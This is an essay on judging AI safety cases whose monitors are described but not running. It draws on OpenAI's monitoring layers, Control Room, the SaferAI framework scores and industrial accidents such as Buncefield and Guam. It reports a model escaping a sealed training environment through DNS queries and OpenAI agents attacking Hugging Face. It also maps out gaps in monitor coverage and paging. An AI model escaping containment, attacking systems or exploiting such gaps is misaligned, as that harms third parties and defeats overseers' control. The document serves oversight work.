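# Evaluating safety claims that rely on monitoring which is specified but not operating

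## Safety cases, monitors and the difference between described and running

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, oil platforms and medical devices, and a regulator or customer reads the case before accepting the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AI companies adopted the method late. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's newly introduced processes. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star"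 and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Many of these arguments rely on a monitor, meaning the whole chain that collects data on a system, scores it, compares the score with a threshold, raises an alert and triggers a response. An author can describe this chain in full even if it is switched off, only partly connected or not yet built, and a reviewer who has only the description cannot tell whether it is running.

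A safety case has three parts. The claim is a proposition about the system, for instance that a service is safe enough to sell to the public. The evidence is material that someone could inspect, such as test results, logs and inspection reports. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the UK's professional network for safety-critical systems, also recommends writing down any assumptions.

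The top-level claim in a safety case is nearly always too large for any single piece of evidence to support, so the author splits it into smaller claims. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that a driverless vehicle or similar machine is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It divides this into one claim about the conditions the machine was designed for and another about what happens outside them, and keeps dividing until it reaches claims that a test can settle.

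### How a monitor becomes a premise

Take an invented company that sells an AI agent service. A customer gives the agent a task, and the agent browses, writes code and sends messages until it has finished; one such task from start to end is a session. The service handles 20,000 sessions a day, of which about 2 are harmful. In a harmful session the agent might break into an account, say, or delete files that it had no permission to touch. The company's documents contain these commitments:

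- A detector scores every session, which makes its coverage (the share of sessions that the monitor sees) complete.
- The detector raises an alert on any session that scores above 0.8, the alarm threshold.
- It catches 95% of harmful sessions, its detection rate.
- It wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, its false-alarm rate.
- A person responds to each alert within 30 minutes.

In the safety case built on these commitments, training makes harmful sessions rare, the detector catches nearly all of those that still occur, and a person stops them before they do much damage. The service is judged safe because the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Engineers call the reduction in risk that a case attributes to one safeguard its safety credit, and here most of the credit beyond training belongs to the detector. Without the premise that the detector catches nearly all the remaining harmful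 sessions, the conclusion doesn't follow, however good the training is.

Suppose the evidence for the premise is a report that the detector flagged 95% of the harmful sessions when the company tested it on recordings. The report may be accurate, but the premise is about today's sessions. To connect the two, the safety case also needs to state that the tested detector is the one now installed, that it is running, that live sessions reach it, that the threshold is still 0.8 and that somebody is on duty. These statements are easy to leave out because they seem obvious. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group allows an assertion without evidence only where its truth is self-evident to practitioners in the field, and asks authors to justify any difference between the setting of the evidence and the setting of the claim. Whether a detector is running at a given time is not self-evident. OpenAI had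 no misalignment monitors active in the internal evaluations that led to its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report.

Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in published work on AI safety cases. In one framework, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. A safety case that cites a monitor's test report as direct evidence that "harmful sessions are caught" has the same defect, because it omits the argument that the monitor is running.

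Developers rely heavily on monitors mostly because tests before release do not find every problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before letting a limited group use it again. In a later post on managing risk, the company says it depends more on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed computing environments) during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. A missing monitor therefore matters most when the other grounds for confidence are weakest.

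A safety case written before a system goes into use consists largely of predictions, which become outdated. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) describes a method for dealing with this. Engineers take each element of the safety argument, identify events in operation that would defeat it, and monitor for them. For example, the claim that a vehicle's object detector meets its safety requirement could be defeated if the fleet missed too many objects in a set period. For each such event, the engineers specify what to monitor, the criterion for judging it and the trigger for action. Without this monitoring, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy point out, evidence against the safety case may exist without the operator's knowledge.

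The same method applies to the agent service's detector. If the detector stopped, that would defeat the company's argument, so by this reasoning somebody should be watching for it. The detector cannot report its own failure because it raises no alerts once it has stopped.

### The chain, link by link

Software in the agent service copies each session's messages, commands and opened files to the detector, which turns them into a number. If the number is above the threshold of 0.8, an alert goes to a person. That person reads the session, decides whether the alarm is genuine, and either dismisses the alert or stops the agent, which is the only step that reduces harm.

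Real chains are longer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response, and Diario TI explains what each does. Small classifiers called activation probes read the model's internal activity, with a low threshold for flagging. A second AI model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent reconstructs the case and can run code in isolation to check it. For sensitive workloads, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs to determine whether to alert a person. Scoring and comparison therefore happen several times, and an event that one layer wrongly clears may never reach the next.

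Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. Even if everything works as designed, an hour can pass between the concern surfacing and the pause.

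A failure at any one step can break the agent service's monitoring. A software update might write sessions to a new location while the detector goes on reading the old, empty one. The scoring model might fail to load, so that every session gets a zero. An engineer tired of false alarms might raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.98 and forget to move it back. The alerts may go to the mailbox of someone who has left, or the duty roster may have nobody on it at weekends.

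None of these breaks changes the safety case, because its documents describe a design and have no connection to the running system. They stay the same until someone edits them. This is why the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group wants the case kept up to date throughout the system's life, and why Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case runs from development through to decommissioning. They call the alternative "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps decisions already made.

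Documents can also become outdated without anyone being at fault. In August 2026, Help Net Security described OpenAI's classifiers as inspecting activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) that a model produced. By the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company's most advanced training runs and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, skipped the probes and went straight to the model-based reviewer. The change may well be an improvement, but an evaluator relying on the August description would test the wrong component.

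### Specified, deployed, operating, effective

Four words help distinguish how far along a monitor is. It is *specified* when documents describe it, *deployed* when someone has installed it, *operating* when it is processing live data, and *effective* when it catches what it is meant to catch in time to matter.

In late October, one of OpenAI's safeguards was still in the first of these states. Diario TI reports that the company was still working on a mechanism to automatically pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. A reader could easily confuse this with the August rule, under which staff are expected to pause activity themselves. Until the engineers finish the mechanism, a safety case can cite only the staff rule.

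The monitor in Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's vehicle fleet example would be deployed but not operating if every car had the counting software installed and the setting that uploads the counts were left off after a repair. An inspector would still find the software in the car. With uploads turned on, the monitor would be operating, but it might still not be effective, because a car cannot count an object it failed to see unless another sensor or a person noticed the object. The daily count could arrive on time for a year and stay low only because the cars were missing objects.

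A case from September 2026 comes closer to showing that monitoring is effective. A model in one of OpenAI's training runs used DNS queries, the look-ups that turn website names into addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. According to Diario TI, which drew on OpenAI's own description, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later. That was soon enough if the concern is a long intrusion into someone else's systems, but too late if the model should never reach the internet at all. Effectiveness depends on which harm the safety case names and how fast that harm unfolds, and one success is not enough to establish a detection rate.

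Evidence that a monitor has reached one state does not establish that it has reached the next. A specification records only an intention. An installation record shows that the monitor was installed on a certain date, but an update, a crash or a deliberate shutdown may have stopped it since. A log of 20,000 scores shows that the detector is processing sessions, but not whether harmful sessions score high. Diario TI notes that in OpenAI's own tests, monitors built on one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught significantly more cases than monitors built on its siblings Terra and Luna, partly because the company had tuned the instructions for Sol. The number of sessions scored would be the same whichever of the three models the monitor used.

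If a monitor has just caught a harmful session in time, it must have been deployed and operating, though it may not match its specification. Engineers sometimes run useful monitors that no document mentions, and a catch by one of those does not support claims about the monitor described in the safety case.

Official guidance can leave the same gap. The York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues explicitly covers only the work engineers do before a system goes into operation, and leaves managing safety afterwards to others. So a company could follow it fully and have a complete safety case before its monitor had processed a single live event.

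### Four failures that look alike from a distance

"The monitoring didn't work" can mean several things, and they call for different repairs.

A monitor that is off produces no scores or alerts. In a weekly summary, the lack of alerts looks the same as if the monitor had run and flagged nothing.

A monitor that runs but misses harmful sessions still produces plenty of scores, but it gives those sessions low ones. The problem is its detection rate, which can be improved with a better detector or a lower threshold, though lowering the threshold causes more false alarms. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the traffic that its probes do not flag to the next layer anyway, because, according to Diario TI, it is still assessing whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

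An excellent detector can be applied to the wrong activity. OpenAI's monitoring of outside customers covers requests with tools made through one of its programming interfaces, the Responses API, but not those made through another, Chat Completions. A reviewer cannot infer the detection rate on the second from a rate measured on the first. A coverage figure therefore needs a stated denominator, because a document can report 100% whether it means all sessions or only all sessions through one interface.

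Finally, alerts may go out and nobody answers them, often because of false alarms. At OpenAI, again according to Diario TI, false alarms prevent round-the-clock paging for every workload. Only alerts about the most advanced training can page someone at any hour. Staff are paged about other traffic during working hours, and paging for internal Codex traffic is off. Staff may still read alerts that did not page them later, but a safety case that promises a response within 30 minutes could not rely on those alerts.

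The agent service has the most obvious of these faults. A reviewer reads the company's safety case, finds the argument orderly, asks to see the detector's settings and discovers that the detector is disabled. According to the documents, every session is still scored and a person responds within 30 minutes. In the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's terms, an argument can be valid, meaning that its conclusion would follow if its premises were true, but not sound because its claims lack support. Here the reviewer knows that the premise about the detector is currently false, not merely unsupported, so the claim resting on it is "defeated" in Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's terms. The training may be as good as the company believes, and perhaps no customer has come to harm. The reviewer does not yet know when somebody disabled the detector, or whether it ever scored a live session.

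## What documents can show about a monitor

The reviewer who found the agent service's detector disabled can still learn something from the company's documents. A monitor that runs all day is no help if it watches for the wrong thing or if nobody has to act on its alerts, and a reviewer can find these design faults by reading.

The company fears that an agent will break into an account or delete files. Such acts would appear in a session's messages, commands and opened files, all of which the detector receives. If the detector received only the agent's final answer to the customer, the reviewer could reject the design without seeing it run. A specification can also show who must respond to an alert. If it names "the security engineer on duty" instead of just saying "a person responds to each alert", the reviewer knows whom to contact.

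Written numbers also give outsiders an agreed standard for checking a promise later. OpenAI's August rule gives staff 30 minutes to dismiss a critical alert or pause the activity. In the September DNS incident, a person began looking soon after the alert, but OpenAI did not stop the work until two and a half hours later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If the August rule applied to that alert, the company missed its deadline by more than an hour.

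A reviewer can reject a monitoring claim because its specification is bad, but a good specification isn't enough to accept the claim, since it doesn't show that the monitor is running. Auditors likewise examine a safeguard's design separately from its operation.

### What a usable specification contains

The signal, criterion and trigger that Hawkins and Ryan Conmy ask for are enough to start building a monitor. A reviewer who has to decide how far to rely on the monitor needs rather more:

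- The hazard or assumption that the monitor watches, in words precise enough to test. "An agent uses a password that the customer did not give it" will do, and "harmful behaviour" will not.
- The signal, meaning which data the monitor reads, from which systems, and which activity it leaves out.
- How often it reads the signal: after every command, every hour, or once when the session ends.
- The alarm threshold, and who may change it.
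- The response and its deadline, including the event that starts the clock.
- The person responsible, by role, with a deputy for nights and holidays.
- What happens when the monitor itself fails: how anybody finds out, and whether the system stops or carries on.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off any job on its research computers. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job gets an ID, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that ID may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request. Model output then ceases within 35 seconds, a delay that comes from temporarily stored permissions. The 35 seconds are counted from the termination request, though, and in September the monitors took up to 15 minutes to notice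 the problem. A safety case that gave 35 seconds as the time needed to stop a misbehaving model would leave out detection and decision, which can take far longer.

Control Room also illustrates the last item on the list. If the service becomes unavailable, it refuses all requests for model output, which engineers call failing closed. But the monitor that should send the termination request is a separate component. As Raj describes it, a monitor that crashed would send no request, and Control Room would keep approving the job. OpenAI may well have another safeguard for that case, and a reviewer should ask what it is.

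The agent service's documents do badly against this list, although they give the threshold and describe the signal reasonably well. They don't define "harmful", so two honest engineers could test the same detector and disagree about whether it catches 95% of harmful sessions. "Scores every session" may mean that the detector scores each session once, at the end. If an agent works for three hours and deletes the files in the first ten minutes, a response within 30 minutes of the alert could come more than three hours after the damage. "Responds" might mean stopping the agent or only opening the message, and the documents don't give the name or role of the person responsible.

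The documents don't cover failure of the detector itself, which is the most important omission here. Suppose the company had specified and built a rule that the service accepts no new sessions once the detector has produced no scores for ten minutes. Whoever disabled the detector would then also have stopped the business, unless they disabled this second safeguard too. Either way, somebody would probably have noticed before the reviewer did.

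### What developers have put in writing

Published commitments from real AI companies tend to be vaguer than this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI scored twelve companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that anyone who disagrees with a score can see the basis for it.

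Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A hypothetical company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall is not due to a lack of known methods.

The group puts monitoring mostly under "risk treatment", where the median was 21% and the imaginary best company again reached 54%. The criteria include monitoring continuously and comparing the results with thresholds set in advance. The group wants companies to keep checking whether a safeguard works, because safeguards may perform differently in use and attackers change their methods even when the model stays the same.

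This rests on a scheme of paired thresholds, which the group took from earlier work by Campos and colleagues. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of danger, and a key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to meet one too. The company should commit to pausing development or deployment if the control threshold cannot be met. For the agent service, the pair might require the detector to catch 95% of attempts once the model can break into an ordinary email account. A disabled detector catches none, so under such a commitment the company would already have to pause. In the assessment's section on risk analysis and thresholds, the median score was 17%, and even the imaginary best company scored only 39%.

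Stelling and colleagues found that much of the weakness was in the wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, or would act "as appropriate", and they promised to develop safeguards instead of specifying them. For the risk of losing control of an AI system, most described open research directions. Companies also often did not identify a responsible person. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail.

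The scores rate documents, and the group lists as a limitation that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. A company with an excellent monitor that it never wrote about would score low, and the agent service could raise its score by describing its detector better, even while the detector is switched off. The group also marked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and acknowledges that the marking involved judgement. A low score can still show that a company has promised nothing definite, which means nobody can later establish that it broke a promise. That matters more now that California can fine large developers for violating their own frameworks. The group also found commitments that had become weaker between versions without clear justification, so a reviewer should ask for the old versions as well as the current one.

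*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing work and concludes that the available safety case templates cover only a limited range of claims, arguments and evidence. It proposes seven families of evidence: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, model-based and operational. It also adds criteria for judging whether evidence is robust, traceable and sufficient for the claim. A monitor's test results would count as empirical evidence, and its logs as operational evidence. Its specification doesn't fit comfortably into any of the seven, because it describes what someone intends to build and doesn't show that they built it.

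Traceability would have helped the reviewer of the agent service. A test report that identified the detector's exact version, threshold and data source would at least allow a comparison with whatever is now installed. Lee and colleagues go further and propose linking safety claims to live measurements. The claim about the detector would then have lost its support when somebody turned the detector off, provided the link was working. They also note that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and may change without notice. If a monitor is built on such a model, its specification can become wrong even if the company running the monitor changes nothing.

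### Verbs and scope in two OpenAI documents

OpenAI published two documents in the autumn of 2026 that an author might cite as proof that the company monitors its models. They need careful reading because they mix descriptions of systems now running with rules, plans and hopes.

OpenAI opens its September document, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, by saying it believes structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run continues. This recommendation does not show whether the runs in progress that week had such documentation. OpenAI says the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, and that it is working on a framework to codify these practices.

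The September advice on monitoring has the same standing. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends live monitoring with high recall (the detection rate) and an alert system that can reach someone on call and automatically pause the affected run. Nobody could test whether recall is "high" without a number. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not models that staff or customers are using.

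The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the document "a good aspirational list" and doubts that even full compliance would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. His main complaint concerns the first item of a monitor's specification. He wants a model's intent or attempt to count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard blocks it. Without that definition, a company could run its monitor as specified and still escalate only the attempts that succeed.

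By November, at least one hoped-for measure had become a requirement. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case. This is much stronger than "should be required", but people break requirements, so a reviewer would want to know whether Control Room issues IDs only to jobs with an approved case or whether OpenAI relies on researchers to follow the rule.

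In the November account of risk management, OpenAI writes that it now monitors its frontier models in "most internal and external deployment settings", and in every internal use that involves tools. The present tense makes this a claim that the monitoring is operating, but "most" allows for exceptions. 日本時事新聞 reports, from the same document, that the company monitors all frontier-model inference (running a model to produce output) in research and internal use. Both statements can be true if the exceptions are all external, or if "settings" and "inference" count different things. Someone writing a safety case for a particular product cannot tell from either statement whether that product is an exception, and would have to ask.

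Elsewhere in the account, a belief could be mistaken for a fact. OpenAI believes that "the responsible approach" is to train frontier models with no live internet access, but the Japanese headline says that training is cut off from the internet. The headline is probably right. The company describes a restructured system that cuts the whole cluster off, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, adds that training resumed on October 1 with the models disconnected. The support for the headline comes from these statements about what engineers did, and OpenAI's belief about the responsible approach adds none.

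One account of a monitor can also omit limits on its scope that another includes. In Raj's account, a failure of Control Room blocks all requests for model output. The Insider reports that the arrangement already applied to research on frontier models and that OpenAI meant to extend it to other work within days. Someone who had read only Raj's account might claim protection for jobs that did not yet have it.

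The table sorts six of these statements by what the company has committed itself to.

| Statement | Kind | Scope | What a reviewer still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured documentation "should be required" (OpenAI, September) | Belief about a rule | Frontier reinforcement learning runs | The rule itself, if there now is one |
| Live monitoring with a high detection rate (The Indian Express) | Recommendation | Reinforcement learning only | A number, and a monitor that meets it |
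| An approved safety case for each job (Raj) | Requirement | Research jobs using agents | A list of running jobs matched to their cases |
| Frontier models under monitoring (OpenAI, November) | Present fact | "Most" settings | The list of exceptions |
| Requests blocked if Control Room fails (The Insider) | Present fact, plus a plan | Frontier research now, other work later | A test, and the date of the extension |
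| Stopping delay cut from 35 seconds to zero (Raj) | Plan | Jobs under Control Room | Nothing yet, as it earns no safety credit |

Other OpenAI documents differ in scope. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk processes to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", so its commitments may not cover a model still in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, includes the heading "Expanding chain-of-thought monitoring", which refers to reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. A reader can infer from "expanding" that coverage was growing, but not how extensive it was.

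Even the present-tense statements are OpenAI's own account of the situation on the day of publication. They are better evidence than a plan but weaker than the records OpenAI presumably used to write them. An author who cites such a statement should give its date and copy its scope exactly.

### When the case becomes paperwork

The best-known example of a safety case that did not match its system is that of the Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane of Britain's Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The government asked a senior lawyer, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

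The Nimrod did have a safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence drew up between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found it full of errors. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so the work became form-filling. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet the project went forward as if the work were finished. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and that the crew would not have died.

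People have little reason to check a premise when they already believe the conclusion, and whoever wrote the agent service's safety case may have been in that position. If the training seems good and no customer has complained, the paragraph about the detector is there to complete the argument, and it hardly occurs to anyone to check whether the detector is on.

The failure of the Nimrod safety case is not a reason for companies to write fewer safety cases. Haddon-Cave regarded that safety case as the best opportunity anyone had to find design flaws that had lain dormant for years. Lee and colleagues value a safety case as a disciplined way to think under uncertainty as well as a means of satisfying regulators. The Nimrod work partly supports both views, because it turned up many unresolved questions about hazards. The failure was to treat the job as complete while those questions remained.

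Writing would probably have helped at the agent service too. An engineer who has to fill in "what happens when the detector fails" must find out who would notice, and might discover within an afternoon that nobody would. A reviewer can look for signs that drafting exposed problems like this, such as a list of them with the changes engineers made to the system in response. A long safety case deserves suspicion if the people who wrote it cannot name any such change. Still, drafting can only expose gaps that exist at the time, and somebody may have disabled the detector since.

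## Incidents in which documented monitoring was not working

The agent service's reviewer knows that the detector is off but not why. Accident investigators have often had to find out why an alarm or a switch was not operating, usually with far more time and legal power than a reviewer has. Their reports give some idea of what to look for.

### Buncefield: a test that could disable the switch

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The vapour spread beyond the site and exploded, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that lasted five days. The fullest account of the causes is the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, which Britain's safety and environment regulators published jointly in 2011, after the criminal trials.

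Tank 912 had two protections against overfilling. A gauge showed the fuel level on a screen in the control room and had three alarms set at increasing heights. Above them was an independent high-level switch, which should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded a final alarm. The gauge stuck at 3.05 that morning, so the screen showed a steady level, below all three alarm points, while the tank went on filling. When the petrol reached the switch, the valves did not close and the final alarm did not sound.

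Contractors had installed the switch on 1 July 2004. It had a test lever. Raising the lever set off the alarm circuit as if the tank were full, and the tester then had to return it to the horizontal and padlock it there. The manufacturer also sold the switch for detecting low levels, and testers lowered the lever to test that version. On a high-level switch, the lower position served no purpose and disabled the device. Without the padlock, the lever could drop there under its own weight. The contractor's staff left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering.

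A technician could therefore raise the lever, hear the alarm, record a pass and leave the tank unprotected. The recorded pass would be accurate only for the moment of the test. According to an article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), maintenance tests found that the switch worked, while operating staff said that it didn't. A reviewer who had only the test certificates would have concluded that it worked.

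Nobody knows when the lever last dropped. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the switch was often inoperable, so it could have been out of action for any part of the 17 months before the explosion. Staff had earlier tolerated longer and more obvious gaps in protection. They knew by early April 2004 that the tank's previous switch had failed, but they used the tank for almost three months until the new one came. A neighbouring tank had run without a switch for at least nine months.

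They also knew about the gauge, which stuck 14 times in the 102 days before the explosion. Supervisors often freed it by winding it to the top and letting it settle. They didn't enter these faults in the defect log, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck. No one had ever connected the red emergency stop button on the screen, which was meant to close the tank valves, and several supervisors didn't know this.

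The depot may have had another alarm. A paper on the website of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, describes a function that compared the movement an operator had entered for a tank with the movement the gauge measured, and could raise an alarm when the two disagreed. Staff had apparently not set it up correctly for Tank 912 that night. The regulators mention a similar alarm as a feature of later versions of the system, so it is unclear whether the depot could have used one.

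The site's operator had submitted the safety report required by law. In it, the operator promised a formal review whenever it replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out for the new switch. A contractor had written the report, and the operator's board never examined it. The regulators later called parts of the report "aspirational".

Suppose the gauge fails in one filling out of 100, and the switch fails on one in 100 of the occasions when it is needed. If the failures are independent, both happen together in one filling out of 10,000. With the switch off, an overflow happens in one filling out of 100, so a safety case that still assumes the switch works understates the overflow rate by a factor of 100.

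### Guam: a temporary setting

Korean Air flight 801 flew into the ground on its approach to Guam on 6 August 1997. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 747-300* records that 228 of the 254 people on board died. The agency runs air traffic control in Guam, and its radar system there included a minimum safe altitude warning, which should alert controllers when an aircraft flies too low but raised no alert for flight 801.

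*Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), a two-page document from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident inquiry, explains why the minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) system could not raise an alert for flight 801. The system had produced so many nuisance alarms that FAA staff agreed to restrict it until they found a better solution. They set it to work only in a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, which is less than 4% of the area within 55 miles. Flight 801 was closer in than the ring.

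Staff prepared the setting that inhibited the warning in March 1993, and it took effect in February 1995. No one wrote the agreement down. In July 1995 evaluators visited the facility and reported that the warning was operating but inhibited, and that the FAA had issued a notice to pilots about it, though nobody has been able to find the notice. Engineers then copied the setting into a new version of the software, which went live in April 1996. By the time of the crash, the temporary measure had been in force for two and a half years.

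The monitoring software was "operating but inhibited." It was running and receiving live radar data, so an inspector who checked only whether it was on could fairly have reported that it was, even though its coverage of the aircraft that needed it was close to zero.

Accounts of the cause differ. FlightGlobal reported a software error, introduced when engineers modified the system to reduce false alarms. According to the NTSB chronology, staff made the change on purpose. The remedy depends on the cause, because programmers can correct an error, but a deliberate change calls for a rule about who may reduce a monitor's coverage, for how long, and whom they must tell.

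The warning could have saved the aircraft only if the tower controller had passed it on and the pilots had acted on it. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* summary gives the crew's handling of the approach as the probable cause and the inhibited warning as a contributing factor. The FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) also lists inadequate quality assurance for the warning system.

The FAA restored the warning on 23 August, 17 days after the crash, with new settings that reduced false alarms to about 18 a day. Staff had waited years for a better solution before the crash gave people a strong reason to look for one.

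The agent service has much the same problem. At its stated rates, the detector wrongly flags about 20 sessions a day and correctly flags about two, so an engineer may have had a similar motive for turning it off.

### The 737 MAX alert and the Equifax certificate

Boeing's 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A cockpit message, "AOA Disagree", should appear if their readings differ too much. Boeing intended the message to be standard on every MAX, but the display software showed it only on aircraft whose airline had bought a separate, optional indicator. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet.

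Boeing's engineers discovered this in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. The company judged that it did not affect safety and postponed the fix to a software update planned for 2020. It told the FAA and the airlines only after a Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. That aircraft had a badly calibrated sensor, and a crew had flown it with the same fault the day before. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that the missing message had deprived the mechanics of a clue. The approved design included the alert, but on most aircraft it had never existed as a working function.

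Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had a device that decrypted network traffic and inspected it for signs of an attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate to decrypt the traffic, and when the certificate expired, encrypted traffic went through uninspected. Attackers entered in May 2017 and spent 76 days taking the personal data of about 148 million people. Equifax staff installed a new certificate on 29 July and noticed suspicious traffic almost at once.

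Official accounts disagree about how long an expired certificate had kept Equifax's monitoring device from inspecting encrypted traffic. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, in *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), puts it at 19 months. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, wrote in *Data Protection* (2018) that the certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach. The date should have been easy to establish, because a certificate contains its own expiry date. Equifax had let more than 300 certificates lapse, which may have added to the confusion. The attack probably lasted as long as it did because the device was not inspecting this traffic, but Equifax had also failed to patch the flaw that let the attackers in, which inspecting traffic would not have fixed.

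### Three months of missing audit logs

OpenAI's customers can download an audit log of administrative actions on their accounts, such as creating an access key, adding a user or changing a spending or usage limit. A customer's security team might feed this log into its own monitor and raise an alert when, say, someone creates a key in the middle of the night. OpenAI (2026) explained on its status page how part of the log stopped.

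In November 2025, OpenAI split a large piece of software into smaller services. One of the new services lacked a setting needed to publish audit events. The service otherwise worked normally, but its audit events were lost. OpenAI had alerts for publishing errors, but an unrelated fault had disrupted them. OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of events. A customer eventually reported the problem.

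OpenAI opened an incident at 16.47 on 19 February 2026 and had installed the correction by 19.04. Engineers fixed the fault in two hours and 17 minutes, but it had gone unnoticed for 81 to 110 days, depending on when in November the migration happened.

The failure affected 18 types of event. OpenAI could rebuild some of the missing entries from other databases, but the field that records who performed each action and from which internet address is permanently lost. For several types, engineers could recover only the latest change to each item. If an intruder had altered a project's settings in December and an employee had altered them again in January, the restored log would show only the January change, and not who made it.

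Restarting a monitor doesn't cover the period when it was off. If the agent service turned its detector on this afternoon, it would still have no scores for the past month. It could score the old sessions if it had kept the recordings, but it would be too late to stop the harm.

OpenAI has since added a check for unexpected drops in volume, counted separately for each type of event. Separate counts are sensible because, if the 18 affected types make up a small part of the total, the total could look normal even when all of them are missing. OpenAI also advised customers to use their own records when investigating that period, which implies that its log is not enough to establish what happened on their accounts.

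### Hugging Face: monitors elsewhere, and warnings that led nowhere

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had invested heavily in chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and "a significant majority" of its internal coding agents' work. They did not cover the cybersecurity evaluations during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

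OpenAI had never extended its monitors to these evaluations, so they had neither broken nor been turned off. It deliberately ran the evaluations with fewer safeguards to learn what its models could do. That is a fair reason to remove safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, since refusals would spoil the measurement. It is a much weaker reason to leave out a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning, which does not stop the model from showing its abilities.

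OpenAI's claim about its coding agents could be true and still be of little use to a reviewer assessing the risk. The evaluations may have been a small share of all activity, but they were where OpenAI asked models to break into software. OpenAI later ran its current monitors over the records and concluded that they would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

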